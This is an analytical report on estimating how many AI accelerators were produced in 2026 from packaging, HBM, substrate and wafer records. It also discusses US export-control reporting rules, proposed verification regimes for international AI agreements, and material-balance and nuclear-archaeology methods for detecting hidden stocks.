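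Its output is small either way. The company expects what it calls core revenue of $940 million to $960 million in 2026. At the same hypothetical price, all of that would buy fewer than 500 systems. The largest square that fits on a wafer covers 45,000 square millimeters, as much as 55 H100 dies. If Cerebras made between 140 and 1,000 systems, each equal to 55 to 125 H100s, the total was between 8,000 and 125,000 H100-equivalents. (These ranges are assumptions.)

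### Graphics memory and low-power memory

Graphics memory (GDDR) is a cheaper alternative to HBM. Its chips sit on the circuit board around the processor, so they need no interposer. Nvidia uses it in gaming cards and in some data-center cards, such as the L40 from 2023. The data-center cards mostly run inference, but they can also train smaller models.

Epoch AI sets L40 sales to zero in its data because little is known about them, so it counts L40 revenue as H100 revenue. One analyst forecast L40 sales of $2 billion to $3 billion for 2023, or 5 to 8 percent of Nvidia's computing revenue in the roughly corresponding fiscal year. That revenue would represent 250,000 to 375,000 cards at a hypothetical $8,000 each, but only 65,000 to 98,000 accelerators at Epoch AI's average H100 price for that year.

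Epoch AI's method gives about $126 billion of Hopper revenue outside China, while Nvidia's chief executive said $100 billion. L40 sales could account for some of the difference, but Epoch AI finds it hard to believe that they came close to $20 billion.

Nvidia has continued to design data-center products with graphics memory. In September 2025 it announced the Rubin CPX, a GPU with 128 GB of GDDR7 for the prefill stage of inference, and planned to release it at the end of 2026. Even on that schedule, the chip would add little to the 2026 total. Some AI developers also use gaming cards. Epoch AI leaves these out of its count, and the parties to an agreement would have to decide whether to include them.

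Low-power memory (LPDDR) is slower still but offers a lot of capacity for its price. Qualcomm announced its AI200 in October 2025, with 768 GB of LPDDR per card and sales to begin in 2026. The same month, Intel announced a data-center GPU code-named Crescent Island, with 160 GB, and planned to send samples to customers in the second half of 2026. Both are for inference, and neither announcement gave a production volume. Qualcomm's first customer, the Saudi company Humain, planned to install 200 megawatts of its systems starting in 2026. That much power could run about 140,000 H100s at 1.4 kilowatts each, including cooling, so even the whole order would probably be about 1 percent of a year's world output.

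### Accelerators with HBM but without CoWoS

Intel's Embedded Multi-die Interconnect Bridge (EMIB) connects neighboring dies through small silicon bridges set into the package substrate, instead of through an interposer. A newer version, EMIB-T, has vertical channels through the bridges that help deliver power to the memory. GeekRadar's *Intel’s 120 mm AI package makes room for memory from three suppliers* (2026) reports that Intel had begun making the first batches of a package about 120 mm square by early December, and had validated HBM from Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron for it. EMIB-T therefore had almost no effect on the number of accelerators finished in 2026.

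That could change quickly, because CoWoS is in short supply. On TSMC's earnings call in July 2026, C.C. Wei said packaging capacity was so tight that it was limiting customers' growth. Wei welcomed EMIB-T, saying it would give customers more flexibility and help TSMC sell more logic wafers, which bring in most of its revenue. When Intel packages a logic die made by TSMC, the accelerator appears in TSMC's wafer records but not in its packaging records.

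Microsoft is the only confirmed customer so far. Shilov (2026), in *Intel 18A yields hit 70% as company signs Microsoft as EMIB customer*, calls it the first company to commit publicly to EMIB. The deal accompanied a long-term supply agreement for Intel's Xeon server processors, and Intel (2026) describes the collaboration as covering Microsoft's Azure cloud in general. It is therefore unclear how much of the packaging is for accelerators.

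The other names come from press reports. Shilov writes in *Intel's EMIB packaging gains traction* (2026) that Google has reportedly chosen EMIB-T over CoWoS-L for its next TPU, code-named Humufish. In *TSMC Welcomes Intel’s EMIB for More Market Flexibility* (2026), TrendForce relays a list of potential customers that also includes Nvidia, for its Feynman GPU, and Amazon, for Trainium 3.

James (2026), in *Google reportedly books Intel for packaging more than 3 million TPUs*, gives a number for 2028. At 16 packages per wafer, 3 million TPUs would need about 188,000 CoWoS wafers. If their packages were as large as nine reticles, only five would fit on a wafer, and they would need 600,000. TSMC's reported target of 260,000 wafers a month comes to 3.1 million a year, so an analyst who counted only CoWoS could miss accelerators equivalent to 6 to 19 percent of TSMC's capacity. (This calculation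 does not come from a source.)

HBM and substrate records would still include these TPUs, since each has memory stacks and one substrate. However, if each substrate measured 120 by 120 mm, an analyst who estimated the number of TPUs by dividing the total substrate area by the area of a 70 by 70 mm substrate would count almost three times as many as there were.

TSMC is developing its own alternatives to CoWoS. *TSMC reportedly develops EMIB-like packaging to counter Intel* (Chen, 2026) describes one modeled on Intel's EMIB. In July, Wei said most of TSMC's packaging was still CoWoS but a cheaper alternative would be mature in about a year. Mass production would follow, according to CNA's *台積電：正開發其他先進封裝方案 再1年左右成熟才可量產* (2026). Wei didn't name the method, so it could be the panel process CoPoS instead of the one in Chen's report.

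Contract packagers are also moving to panels. CNA reported the same day that Taiwan's Powertech planned a $400 million joint venture in Singapore with Broadcom for panel-level packaging. The venture might eventually package the TPUs that Broadcom handles for Google, though the headline doesn't mention them.

DIGITIMES's *Global Data Center AI Chip Packaging Market Forecast 2024-2030* predicts that CoWoS and similar methods will keep the largest share of the market. It puts Taiwanese companies' share of packaging revenue for AI and other high-performance data-center chips at 76 percent, falling to around 70 percent by 2030. These companies include contract packagers such as ASE and Powertech. Complete records from Taiwan would therefore leave out roughly a quarter of the market by value.

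It also predicts growth in system-on-wafer packaging, which joins many dies into one wafer-sized package. One such package could replace dozens of ordinary accelerators, so the number of packages would become a poor measure of computing capacity. Counting the logic dies in each package would avoid this problem.

### Other products on the CoWoS lines

AI agents, which carry out long tasks by calling other software, need ordinary processors (CPUs) as well as accelerators. Wei said CPUs were resurging in AI data centers and that TSMC was working with customers to balance its wafer supply among CPUs, GPUs and other accelerators. Some of these CPUs use CoWoS. Morgan Stanley expects them to raise AMD's use of CoWoS and reduce Nvidia's share in 2027, according to Yang.

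AMD sells both CPUs and accelerators, so an analyst could easily assume that its larger allocation means more accelerators. At 16 accelerators per wafer, counting 10,000 CPU wafers as accelerator wafers would overstate the total by 160,000 accelerators.

Network chips also use advanced packaging. Wei said TSMC had started production of COUPE, a platform for building optical connections into chip packages, and expected it to become fairly important within a few years. TSMC has planned to combine COUPE with CoWoS. If it does, a growing number of switch chips will use the same packaging lines as AI accelerators.

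The case for packaging records depends on accelerators' share of CoWoS, the *a* in the earlier error formula. In 2025 the four American designers used about 87 percent of it. The table shows the effect of lower accelerator shares, which are hypothetical because Yang's article gives no percentages.

| Accelerators' share of CoWoS | Effect of a 5% error in the total | Effect of a 10% error in other buyers' use |
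|---|---|---|
| 87% | 5.7% | 1.5% |
| 80% | 6.3% | 2.5% |
| 70% | 7.1% | 4.3% |
| 60% | 8.3% | 6.7% |

Even at 60 percent, the packaging total would remain far better for counting accelerators than the 2025 total for advanced logic wafers. Its advantage over the 3 nm total could be small or disappear in 2027, when AI is expected to take 86 percent of 3 nm output. But that 86 percent includes CPUs, so growth in CPUs would make both totals less useful.

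HBM can help distinguish AI accelerators from these products, because few server processors or network chips use it. If a packager's logs record which packages received HBM stacks, an inspector can use them to exclude most of the other products. Outsiders don't have these logs, and figures for "advanced packaging" cover an even wider range of products. Chen reported in September that Nvidia and Apple dominated TSMC's advanced processes and packaging, but much of Apple's packaging is probably InFO, not CoWoS.

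### How much of 2026 does each record miss?

World output in 2025 was more than 10 million H100-equivalents. TSMC probably packaged almost twice as many CoWoS wafers in 2026 as in 2025, and newer accelerators do more arithmetic per wafer, so a plausible range for 2026 is 20 million to 30 million. This range is this report's own estimate, and the public data allow only a rough one.

| Accelerators without HBM | Main use | H100-equivalents in 2026 |
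|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Groq 3 | Inference | 175,000 to 2.1 million |
| Huawei Ascend 950PR (probably no HBM) | Inference | 380,000 |
| Cerebras | Training and inference | 8,000 to 125,000 |
| Cards with GDDR, and other chips with LPDDR | Mostly inference | 0 to 1 million |
| **Total** | | **0.56 million to 3.6 million** |

The last range is little more than a guess. Its upper end is 5 percent of the lower world total, based on the forecast for the L40 and on the assumption that such cards have lost market share to Nvidia's large rack systems.

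To estimate what TSMC's packaging records miss, the next table also assumes that other companies packaged 8 to 30 percent of the accelerators that use HBM. The low figure is DIGITIMES's estimate for 2025. The high figure is roughly the contract packagers' share of capacity in 2026, though some of that capacity may only be used to finish work TSMC started.

| Complete records of | Main omissions | Share of 2026 capacity missed |
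|---|---|---|
| HBM from all suppliers | Accelerators without HBM | 2% to 18% |
| HBM from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron | The same, plus Huawei's accelerators with Chinese HBM | 2% to 19% |
| CoWoS at TSMC | Accelerators without HBM, or packaged elsewhere | 10% to 43% |
| Logic wafers at TSMC | Groq 3 and Huawei's Ascends | 4% to 15% |
| Substrates from all suppliers | Cerebras, which mounts its chip without an ordinary substrate | Less than 1% |

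TSMC's CoWoS records miss the most accelerators, mainly because nobody has published how many accelerators other companies package from start to finish. Records from every packager that attaches HBM would miss about as many as HBM records do. Substrate records miss the fewest, but the public totals still mix accelerators with other products.

The Groq 3 accounts for most of the uncertainty about HBM. It would also distort a count of chips more than a count of computing capacity. UBS expected Nvidia to make 7.4 million GPUs in 2026, and the range for Groq 3 chips runs from a tenth to half of that number.

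HBM records would miss much less of the capacity for training large models, since most chips without HBM are designed for inference. But some training also involves inference. In reinforcement learning, a model generates many answers and then learns from the ones that score well. Developers could generate the answers on inference chips and use accelerators with HBM only to update the model.

### Would counting HBM drive designers away from it?

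Epoch AI's timeline of Nvidia's chips for China shows that designers can respond to rules within months. Nvidia began shipping the A800, a version of its A100 that complied with American export controls, in October 2022. The United States banned the A800 and the similar H800 a year later, and by February 2024 Nvidia was shipping the H20. But these chips were modified versions of existing products, whereas switching from HBM to another kind of memory requires a new logic die, because the circuits that communicate with the memory are part of that die.

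There is little evidence that export rules have pushed Nvidia toward chips without HBM. After a report that it would ship Groq-based chips to China by year-end, Nvidia said it had no China-specific version on its roadmap (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia denies report it will ship Groq-based LPUs to China by year-end*). The statement doesn't rule out selling the standard version there.

Using on-chip memory to avoid being counted would be expensive. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fits in four B300s. The same model would need 2,000 chips with half a gigabyte of SRAM each, or about 29 wafers even if every die worked. Common training methods need around 16 bytes per parameter, which would raise the numbers to 56 B300s or 32,000 SRAM chips. These figures are illustrative. A government that did this to avoid HBM records would need so many logic wafers that it might show up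 in the fab's records instead.

Low-power memory is a more realistic route, because its main drawback is lower speed. A buyer might need two 950PRs to match one 910C on tasks that depend on memory bandwidth. If an agreement restricted only accelerators with HBM, using the extra chips could be worthwhile. Shortages and export controls on HBM already give designers a reason to use low-power memory. An agreement could weaken the incentive to switch by limiting computing capacity regardless of memory type and using HBM records only as evidence of how much capacity exists.

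None of this affects the records of accelerators made before such an agreement. Companies chose the memory for their 2024 and 2025 models for performance, price and availability, and had no reason to evade a count of HBM. But an inspector who used the same method for later years would have to check which memory each new design uses.

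## Who holds these records, and who can demand them?

An inspector who wants to know which memory a new accelerator uses, or how many packages a factory finished, has to ask the companies that did the work. Outside China, most of these companies are in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the United States. China has its own suppliers, and Huawei increasingly depends on them.

| Stage | Main companies outside China | Main companies in China | Internal records that would give a count |
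|---|---|---|---|
| Packaging | TSMC, ASE, Powertech and UMC (Taiwan); Amkor and Intel (United States); Samsung (South Korea) | SJ Semiconductor, JCET, Tongfu | Lot histories and final test logs |
| HBM | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea); Micron (United States) | CXMT, XMC | Shipping records by stack |
| Package substrates | Ibiden (Japan); Unimicron (Taiwan) | Unclear | Orders and shipments for each substrate design |
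| Logic dies | TSMC (Taiwan); Samsung (South Korea) | SMIC | Lot histories and wafer test logs |

All of these companies know far more than they publish. Based on published figures and analysts' estimates of packaging, Nvidia could have made between 4.4 million and 9.2 million accelerators in 2025. TSMC's internal lot records would show how many packages of each design it finished, so TSMC and its partners could presumably give a nearly exact number.

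Nvidia could give one too. But an inspector checking an American declaration would want evidence from companies that had no part in writing it.

A government can usually compel a company to hand over records if the company has its headquarters or a factory in that government's territory. Intel is American but has a packaging plant in Malaysia, so two governments could demand some of the same records. American export rules reach further than most because they cover many chips that foreign factories make with American technology. The United States can therefore require reports from TSMC.

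No government outside China has comparable power over CXMT or SJ Semiconductor. Both companies gave Chinese regulators some figures when they applied to list their shares, but an outside inspector could see their lot records only with Beijing's consent. China would have reason to distrust the records on Nvidia's accelerators, since nearly all those records belong to companies in the United States or in places that rely on the United States for security. Chinese inspectors would probably insist on seeing the original records instead of a summary.

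### Customer confidentiality

Suppliers treat their customers' orders as confidential. In September 2021, during a worldwide chip shortage, the US Commerce Department asked chip companies to voluntarily provide data on their inventories, orders and largest customers. TSMC responded but said it had disclosed no customer-specific data.

A contract could forbid a foundry to analyze a customer's design file, even if the foundry also packages the chip. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control agency, noted this in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), a rule meant to stop Chinese companies from ordering AI chips through intermediaries. BIS therefore relied on facts that manufacturers can check without the file, such as the process generation and the approximate number of transistors.

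Counting packages needs even less information. For a world total, TSMC could report only how many packages it finished and how many HBM stacks each one contained, without naming its customers. An inspector would need the names only to divide the total between countries. Even without names, a competitor could probably recognize Nvidia's orders in a breakdown by package size, because Nvidia took more than half of TSMC's CoWoS capacity in 2025. Companies would be more likely to agree to show the figures to an inspector bound to secrecy than to publish them.

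### What US rules require when HBM goes to a packager

American law already requires some companies to compare the number of HBM stacks sent to a packager with the number that come back. In December 2024, BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls* introduced controls on HBM and created an exception that lets suppliers export some older HBM without a license. The exception's conditions, listed in BIS's *License Exception High Bandwidth Memory (HBM)*, depend on where the packager has its headquarters.

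A packager from the United States or a listed trusted country or territory, such as Taiwan, must confirm in writing that it packaged the memory and sent it to the named chip designer. The text does not require the packager to match quantities.

Any other packager must send the finished packages back to the memory exporter. The exporter must then confirm that they contain as many HBM units as it sent. If the numbers differ by more than 1 percent, the exporter must explain the gap before it forwards the packages or ships any more HBM to that designer or packager. If it can't, it must report the gap to BIS within 60 days of finding it, giving both quantities, the names of the designer and packager, and what it has done to resolve the problem.

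The 1 percent limit is strict compared with ordinary packaging losses. If an exporter sent 100,000 stacks, a gap of 1,000 would be acceptable, which is enough memory for 125 accelerators with eight stacks each. But at the yields of 95 to 99 percent that Epoch AI assumes for CoWoS-S, failed packages would contain 1,000 to 5,000 stacks. (This calculation does not come from a source.) Unless the failed packages come back and count toward the total, exporters would often have to document scrap to explain the gap, and an inspector drawing up a material balance would need that same information.

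The exception also bans sales to distributors and allows intermediaries only if the packager hired them for freight or customs work. The ban on distributors matters because Epoch AI based its estimate of smuggled HBM on unusual revenue at two distributors.

These records cover very little of the memory in AI accelerators. The exception applies only to HBM that transfers less than 3.3 GB per second per square millimeter of its area. For a stack measuring 11 by 11 mm, the limit is about 400 GB per second (an unsourced conversion), while each stack in an H100 transfers about 670. In most cases the finished package must also fall below the performance limits for controlled AI chips.

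The controls are aimed at China, so SK Hynix doesn't need the exception to send HBM to TSMC for an Nvidia accelerator. No one has to reconcile those quantities for BIS. Chinese companies also stockpiled most of their foreign HBM before the rule applied, so any count of those stacks would have to come from Samsung's commercial records or South Korean customs.

US customs data won't fill the gap. *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPE C71* (2024), a US Census Bureau notice, gives exports under the HBM exception their own code, and BIS requires export filings to state the quantity and value of the goods. A search for that code would find HBM shipped from the United States under the exception, but not HBM shipped from South Korea to Taiwan.

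### What packagers certify under the foundry rule

The January 2025 rule, often called the foundry due diligence rule, deals with logic dies. It tells foundries and packagers to presume that any logic chip made on a 16 nm or 14 nm process, or a newer one, is a controlled data-center chip. As first written, the rule gave them three ways to overcome that presumption:

- The chip's designer is on a list that BIS has approved, or meets the conditions to count as "authorized".
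- The foundry packages the chip itself outside China and certifies that the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
- A packager on a second approved list does the packaging and certifies the same thing.

The company estimates the number of transistors by multiplying each die's area by the density its manufacturing process allows. At 100 million transistors per square millimeter, for example, a package would reach the limit with 300 square millimeters of silicon.

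For packages without HBM, the limit rises to 35 billion transistors in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029. A packager using the higher limit must certify that the package contains no HBM. Before 2027, it has no reason under this rule to mention HBM. Even from 2027, the certificate describes what is in a package but not how many packages the company made.

The rule does require foundries to send BIS a quarterly report of the AI chips they make for authorized designers, including the model and the quantity sold. However, the reports do not have to cover chips made for designers on the approved list. The original list had 33 companies, including Nvidia, AMD, Amazon, Broadcom, Microsoft, Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet. These companies design nearly all the accelerators sold outside China, so the quarterly reports leave out most of the world's output.

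BIS could ask for more, because in the rule it reserves the right to impose reporting requirements on approved designers and packagers that raise national security or foreign policy concerns. Its list of 24 approved packagers would also be a useful starting point for an inspector, because it includes TSMC, ASE, Amkor, Intel, Samsung, Powertech and UMC.

Another American rule, published in January 2026, requires applicants for licenses to export some AI chips to China to state how many units of the product they have already shipped in the United States (Federal Register, 2026). If Nvidia applied to export H200s under this policy, BIS should have the company's own count of H200s shipped in the United States up to that date. That count would not include shipments to other countries or unsold stock.

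Legislators have asked about memory too. Moolenaar (2026), the chairman of the House Select Committee on China, worried that Chinese orders would take memory from American customers, and asked the Commerce Department for a briefing on the supply of HBM3E. To answer in full, the department would need to know how much HBM3E the three memory makers had promised each customer.

### Are the rules still in force?

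Both rules appear to be in force as of early December 2026. The HBM exception was still in Lexaris' *15 CFR Part 740*, a copy of the regulations from August 2026. BIS amended that part in November, but the summary of its new rule mentions no change to the exception. A related temporary license covering some HBM and advanced chips expires on December 31, 2026, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of BIS’s December 5, 2024, Chip Controls*.

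The foundry rule's status was less clear for about 18 months. In May 2025, BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a separate rule requiring licenses for AI chips worldwide. The Senate Banking Committee (2026) argued in a letter that the foundry rule relied on those license requirements and worked only if the government enforced them. Moolenaar thought the announcement left it unclear whether TSMC could send unpackaged dies to unapproved designers outside China without the required checks, and asked BIS to confirm that the foundry rule still applied.

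BIS had continued to amend the rule in the meantime. Its *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved a deadline for designers from April to December 31, 2026. But it is unclear whether every foundry kept filing quarterly reports during those 18 months, so a missing report may not mean that a foundry made no AI chips for authorized designers.

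BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) largely settled the question. The rule took effect on November 19, formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule and kept the foundry rule's presumption in a stricter form. 이 (2026), in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, reports that some designers, including those located in or owned from China, Russia, Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, can no longer rely on a foundry's or packager's certificate. The aim is to stop Chinese companies from setting up shell companies in Southeast Asia and splitting their designs into chips that stay below the transistor limit.

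The new BIS rule on remote access to GPUs does little to help anyone count memory. Its main new control, on data centers that serve Chinese companies, does not cover HBM, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

Most of these quarterly counts could also end in 2027 unless BIS extends the December 31 deadline again. After that date, a designer can be authorized only if it has applied for the approved list, and only for 180 days. Once BIS approves a designer, foundries no longer have to report its chips.

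### How long do the records last?

BIS treats the HBM confirmations as export-control documents, which companies generally have to keep for five years and show to the agency on request. In 2030, a company could therefore discard a confirmation from early 2025. Five years would be too short for an agreement that began in 2030 and tried to count accelerators made since 2022.

Most of the relevant records lack even that protection. American export rules probably don't require SK Hynix to keep records of HBM it sent to Taiwan for Nvidia, so whether those records are kept depends on other countries' laws and the company's own policies. Manufacturers presumably keep some lot and test records longer because they may need them to investigate failures, but they rarely publish for how long.

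Governments could protect the records long before anyone agrees on inspections. Under the same American rules, a company may not destroy an export record after an agency has asked for it. Taiwan, South Korea and Japan could order their companies to preserve packaging, HBM and substrate records from 2022 onward. Such an order wouldn't make companies disclose anything about their customers, so it should meet less resistance than a demand for the data.

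### What verification proposals ask for

Proposals for international agreements focus on accelerators that have not been made yet. *How to Catch a GPU* compares eight such proposals. Six would track chip production and seven would register chip locations, but only three call for fab inspections. The paper describes its own plan to track every new chip as feasible because TSMC dominates CoWoS and only three companies make HBM, though that count leaves out CXMT.

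*How to Catch a GPU* assesses only whether monitoring is technically possible. It sets aside legal, commercial and sovereignty problems, which include most of the obstacles to getting a packager's records. TSMC's lines may be technically easy to monitor, but Taiwan, TSMC and its customers would still have to agree to it.

For existing chips, *How to Catch a GPU* relies mainly on owners' declarations when the agreement begins. Inspectors would then search for undeclared chips using satellite images, power use, interviews and whistleblowers. The paper's list of methods for finding hidden chips mentions sales records but has no category for old packaging or memory records. The paper notes that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of an estimated 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. Packaging records could test the 20.2 million estimate, but they wouldn't show who owns the other 4.5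 million chips.

The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* goes further on both points. It lists HBM production and packaging among the stages to monitor. It would locate existing chips through supply-chain tracking, mandatory reporting, intelligence work and short-notice inspections. It would also ban groups of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s outside monitored facilities, so even a small error in the starting total could hide many violations. If inspectors had packagers' and memory makers' records as well as the sales records the treaty would collect, they would have a figure that did not come from the chip sellers.

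The draft also gives the United States and China joint control of the agreement and allows each to verify the other's compliance independently. That could make Chinese records easier to obtain, since Beijing would have to open its own packagers and memory makers to get similar access to American suppliers. According to the draft, however, verification could leak sensitive information and impose costs on industry.

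The 2025 survey *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* has the most useful proposal for counting accelerators from their parts, because its inspectors would audit inventories as well as transfers. An audit on the first day of an agreement would show how many HBM stacks and unpackaged dies each company held. That figure, combined with old production and shipping records, would help inspectors work out how many parts had already gone into accelerators. Without the old records, the audit would only be a starting point for future counts.

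Mauricio Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, recommended building an incomplete verification system early, with legal powers and precedents that governments could quickly extend. BIS set a small precedent of this kind with the HBM exception, which requires companies to count the stacks they send and the stacks they get back, and to explain any difference. To cover leading accelerators, governments would have to apply the same requirement to newer HBM and to trusted packagers such as TSMC.

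## How large a hidden stock could these records expose?

Nuclear inspectors have to check whether a plant can account for all of its uranium or plutonium, and the equation they use works equally well for memory stacks. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) calls the result "material unaccounted for":

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − scrap − closing stock

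The table applies this to HBM at a packaging site over one year. The site and its numbers are invented, and none of the worked examples in this section come from a source.

| | HBM stacks |
|---|---|
| Opening stock | 3.0 million |
| Received from memory makers | +50.0 million |
| Shipped inside finished accelerators | −47.0 million |
| Scrapped | −1.5 million |
| Closing stock | −4.0 million |
| **Unaccounted for** | **0.5 million** |

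The gap is 1 percent of the stacks received, or 500,000 stacks, which is enough for 62,500 accelerators with eight stacks each. That many accelerators would make a huge site. All the HBM sold in 2025 would have been equivalent to between 54 million and 81 million stacks of the type used in a B300.

62,500 accelerators could be hard to find once hidden. *How to Catch a GPU* estimates that satellites reliably detect data centers above 10 megawatts, or about 10,000 H100-equivalents. If each accelerator were equivalent to an H100, seven sites could hold them all with each site below that limit. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking chips instead of searching for secret data centers, partly because developers may learn to train one model across many small sites.

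### How big a gap has to be

The IAEA distinguishes between items, which inspectors can identify one by one, such as fuel assemblies, and bulk material, such as powder or liquid. A plant that handles only items should have no gap between its records and its measured stock, and inspectors investigate any gap they find. A plant that handles bulk material will almost always have a gap, because no measurement is exact. The IAEA expects a typical error of 0.2 percent of the material at a uranium enrichment plant and 1 percent at a plutonium reprocessing plant. It expects 4 percent for separate stores of scrap and 25 percent for separate stores of waste.

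HBM stacks are items, so in principle their gap should also be zero. In practice, a packager might throw away failed packages without recording every stack in them, or count its warehouse a few days late. Shipments in transit also create a gap. Suppose a site receives 50 million stacks a year, or about 137,000 a day. If the memory maker records each stack when it leaves the factory and the packager records it a week later, their ledgers will differ by about 960,000 stacks, enough for 120,000 accelerators. The IAEA avoids this problem by matching each shipment with its receipt.

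Suppose that the invented site's figures for receipts and shipments have typical errors of 0.2 percent, its two stock counts 1 percent, and its scrap figure 10 percent. If the errors are independent, the typical error in the whole balance, in thousands of stacks, is:

√(100² + 94² + 30² + 40² + 150²) ≈ 209

Scrap contributes the most to the typical error, although it is only 3 percent of the stacks received. The gap of 500,000 stacks is 2.4 times the typical error, and an honest site would have a gap that large about once in 120 years. If the typical error were 1 percent of receipts, an honest site would have one about every six years.

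An inspector has to decide how large a gap should trigger an investigation. If the inspector accepts a 5 percent chance of investigating an honest site, the chance of detecting a theft reaches 95 percent only when the thief takes about 3.3 times the typical error.

| Typical error, as a share of 50 million stacks | Hidden accelerators needed for a 95% chance of detection |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 21,000 |
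| 0.42% (the invented site) | 86,000 |
| 1% | 206,000 |
| 5% | 1.03 million |
| 10% | 2.06 million |

Public estimates of HBM supply belong near the bottom of this table at best. A packager's own ledgers could belong near the top, but even there the smallest detectable stock is far above one draft treaty's limit of 16 H100s.

A thief could also take a little each year. If 250,000 stacks went missing annually, the gap in any one year would be only 1.2 times the typical error. After four years, a million stacks would be missing. If each year's errors were independent, the typical error in the four-year total would be only about twice that of a single year, so the gap would be 2.4 times the typical error. The IAEA keeps a running total like this for each plant. A running total doesn't help if the same mistake recurs every year, such as undercounting scrap, because the accumulated error then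 grows as fast as the theft.

The balance also doesn't track accelerators after they leave the factory. If a packager ships accelerators to a secret buyer and records a false name, its stacks still balance. Catching that requires a second balance for the whole country, comparing the accelerators it made or imported with those it exported, destroyed or declared. The public version of that comparison has a far larger gap. Of the 20.2 million AI chips in *How to Catch a GPU*, 3.36 million, or 17 percent, belong to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners outside China. Most of these chips are probably in ordinary commercial use, but inspectors would have to check.

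### Comparing three records of the same accelerators

The number of accelerators can be estimated separately from interposers, substrates and HBM stacks, so a false entry in one record should disagree with the other two. Suppose a packager starts with parts for a million accelerators with eight HBM stacks each, and 980,000 of the finished accelerators work. To hide 100,000 of these, it declares only 880,000 and reports the memory in the hidden ones as scrap.

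| Record | Parts used | Recorded as scrap | Accelerators implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interposers | 1,000,000 | 20,000 | 980,000 |
| Substrates | 1,000,000 | 20,000 | 980,000 |
| HBM stacks | 8,000,000 | 960,000 | 880,000 |
| Packager's declaration | | | 880,000 |

An inspector who checked only the memory would find nothing wrong. The other two records are each 100,000 higher than the declaration, and to make them match, the packager would have to write off 100,000 interposers and 100,000 substrates as well. Its reported yield would then fall from 98 percent to 88 percent. This would look suspicious for a mature process, because TSMC says it gets at least 98 percent, and the inspector could ask to see the broken packages. In the first months of a new product, 88 percent might be believable, which makes a product launch the best time to hide accelerators.

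As with the material balance, a disagreement between two counts is evidence of a hidden stock only if it exceeds the errors in the records. If two independent counts each have a typical error of 1 percent, the difference between them has a typical error of 1.4 percent, so a 10 percent disagreement is very unlikely to come from error alone. If each count has a typical error of 10 percent, as an outsider's might, error alone could easily produce the same disagreement.

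Agreement between the counts is useful only if they don't share the same mistakes. In the example, an analyst who applied the packager's false 88 percent yield to all three parts would get 880,000 from each. Averaging three counts with typical errors of 3 percent reduces the error to 1.7 percent if the errors are independent, but only to 2.8 percent if they mostly move together, with a correlation of 0.8.

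It is therefore better to take each count from a different company, and to get the scrap figure by inspecting the scrap. To hide accelerators from an inspector who has the suppliers' sales ledgers, a packager would need either help from both the memory maker and the substrate maker, or enough broken parts to pass off the missing accelerators as scrap.

### What reactor graphite can show

A government that controls all of these companies could falsify every document. Nuclear researchers faced the same problem with plutonium. *Nuclear Archaeology* (Fetter, 1993) describes how to check a declaration of past production against evidence from permanent parts of the reactor.

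The method works best in reactors that use graphite to slow down neutrons. Graphite contains traces of other elements, such as titanium. When one of these atoms absorbs a neutron, it becomes a different isotope, so the proportions of the isotopes show how many neutrons passed through the graphite over the reactor's life. Neutrons also turn uranium fuel into plutonium, so a model of the reactor can be used to estimate from these proportions how much plutonium it made. According to *A Graphite Isotope Ratio Method*, the estimate doesn't require a detailed operating history, although having one makes it more precise.

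*Establishing Confident Accounting for Russian Weapons Plutonium* (Wood, Reid and colleagues, 2002) describes a full-scale test at the Trawsfynydd power station in Wales. A team led by an American government laboratory took 90 graphite samples from one reactor and estimated that it had made 3.63 tonnes of plutonium, with a typical error of 5.2 percent. The official report, the *Trawsfynydd Plutonium Estimate*, confirms that the team didn't know the operator's figure when it made its own. The two figures were within 0.3 percent of each other.

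The close match was partly luck, since a method with a typical error of 5.2 percent should come that close only about one time in 20. The estimated error of 189 kg is a better guide to how far off the estimate for the next reactor might be. That is almost 24 times the 8 kg of plutonium that the IAEA treats as a significant quantity.

Other published error figures are similar. *Antineutrino reactor safeguards* (2013) gives an error of 1 to 5 percent for the graphite method. The table shows how Wood and colleagues expected the error to depend on what inspectors know.

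| Case | Typical error |
|---|---|
| One reactor, about 30 samples, little known about how it ran | 7% |
| One Russian reactor, with realistic knowledge of how it ran | 2.55% |
| All 13 Russian reactors together, at 5% each with independent errors | 1.4% |

The last figure is optimistic. Wood and colleagues acknowledge that the errors would not be fully independent, because the reactors have similar designs and the laboratories would use similar methods. A correlation of 0.2 would raise the 1.4 percent to 2.6 percent. Graphite also can't show how much plutonium the operators lost when extracting it from the fuel, which adds an uncertainty of 1 to 2 percent.

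Even so, the method would have been a big improvement on what was known about Russia. One Russian researcher estimated the country's weapons plutonium at 125 tonnes, then at 150 tonnes a few weeks later, before returning to the first figure. The 25-tonne difference is enough for about 3,500 warheads. Some Russian sites had lost or destroyed their records, and the only complete accounts appeared to be financial records of transfers from the atomic energy ministry to the defense ministry. The United States had much better records and still could not account for 2.8 tonnes out of 111.4. Wood and colleagues think much of the missing plutonium is in waste at Hanford, an American production site.

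Past uranium production is harder to estimate because enrichment plants contain no graphite. *Measuring Very Low Radiation Doses in PTFE for Nuclear Forensic Enrichment Reconstruction* (2021) cites an uncertainty of 120 tonnes either way, enough for about 5,000 weapons. The paper proposes measuring radiation damage in a plastic used in the plants' equipment, which could show whether a plant produced weapons-grade uranium or reactor fuel.

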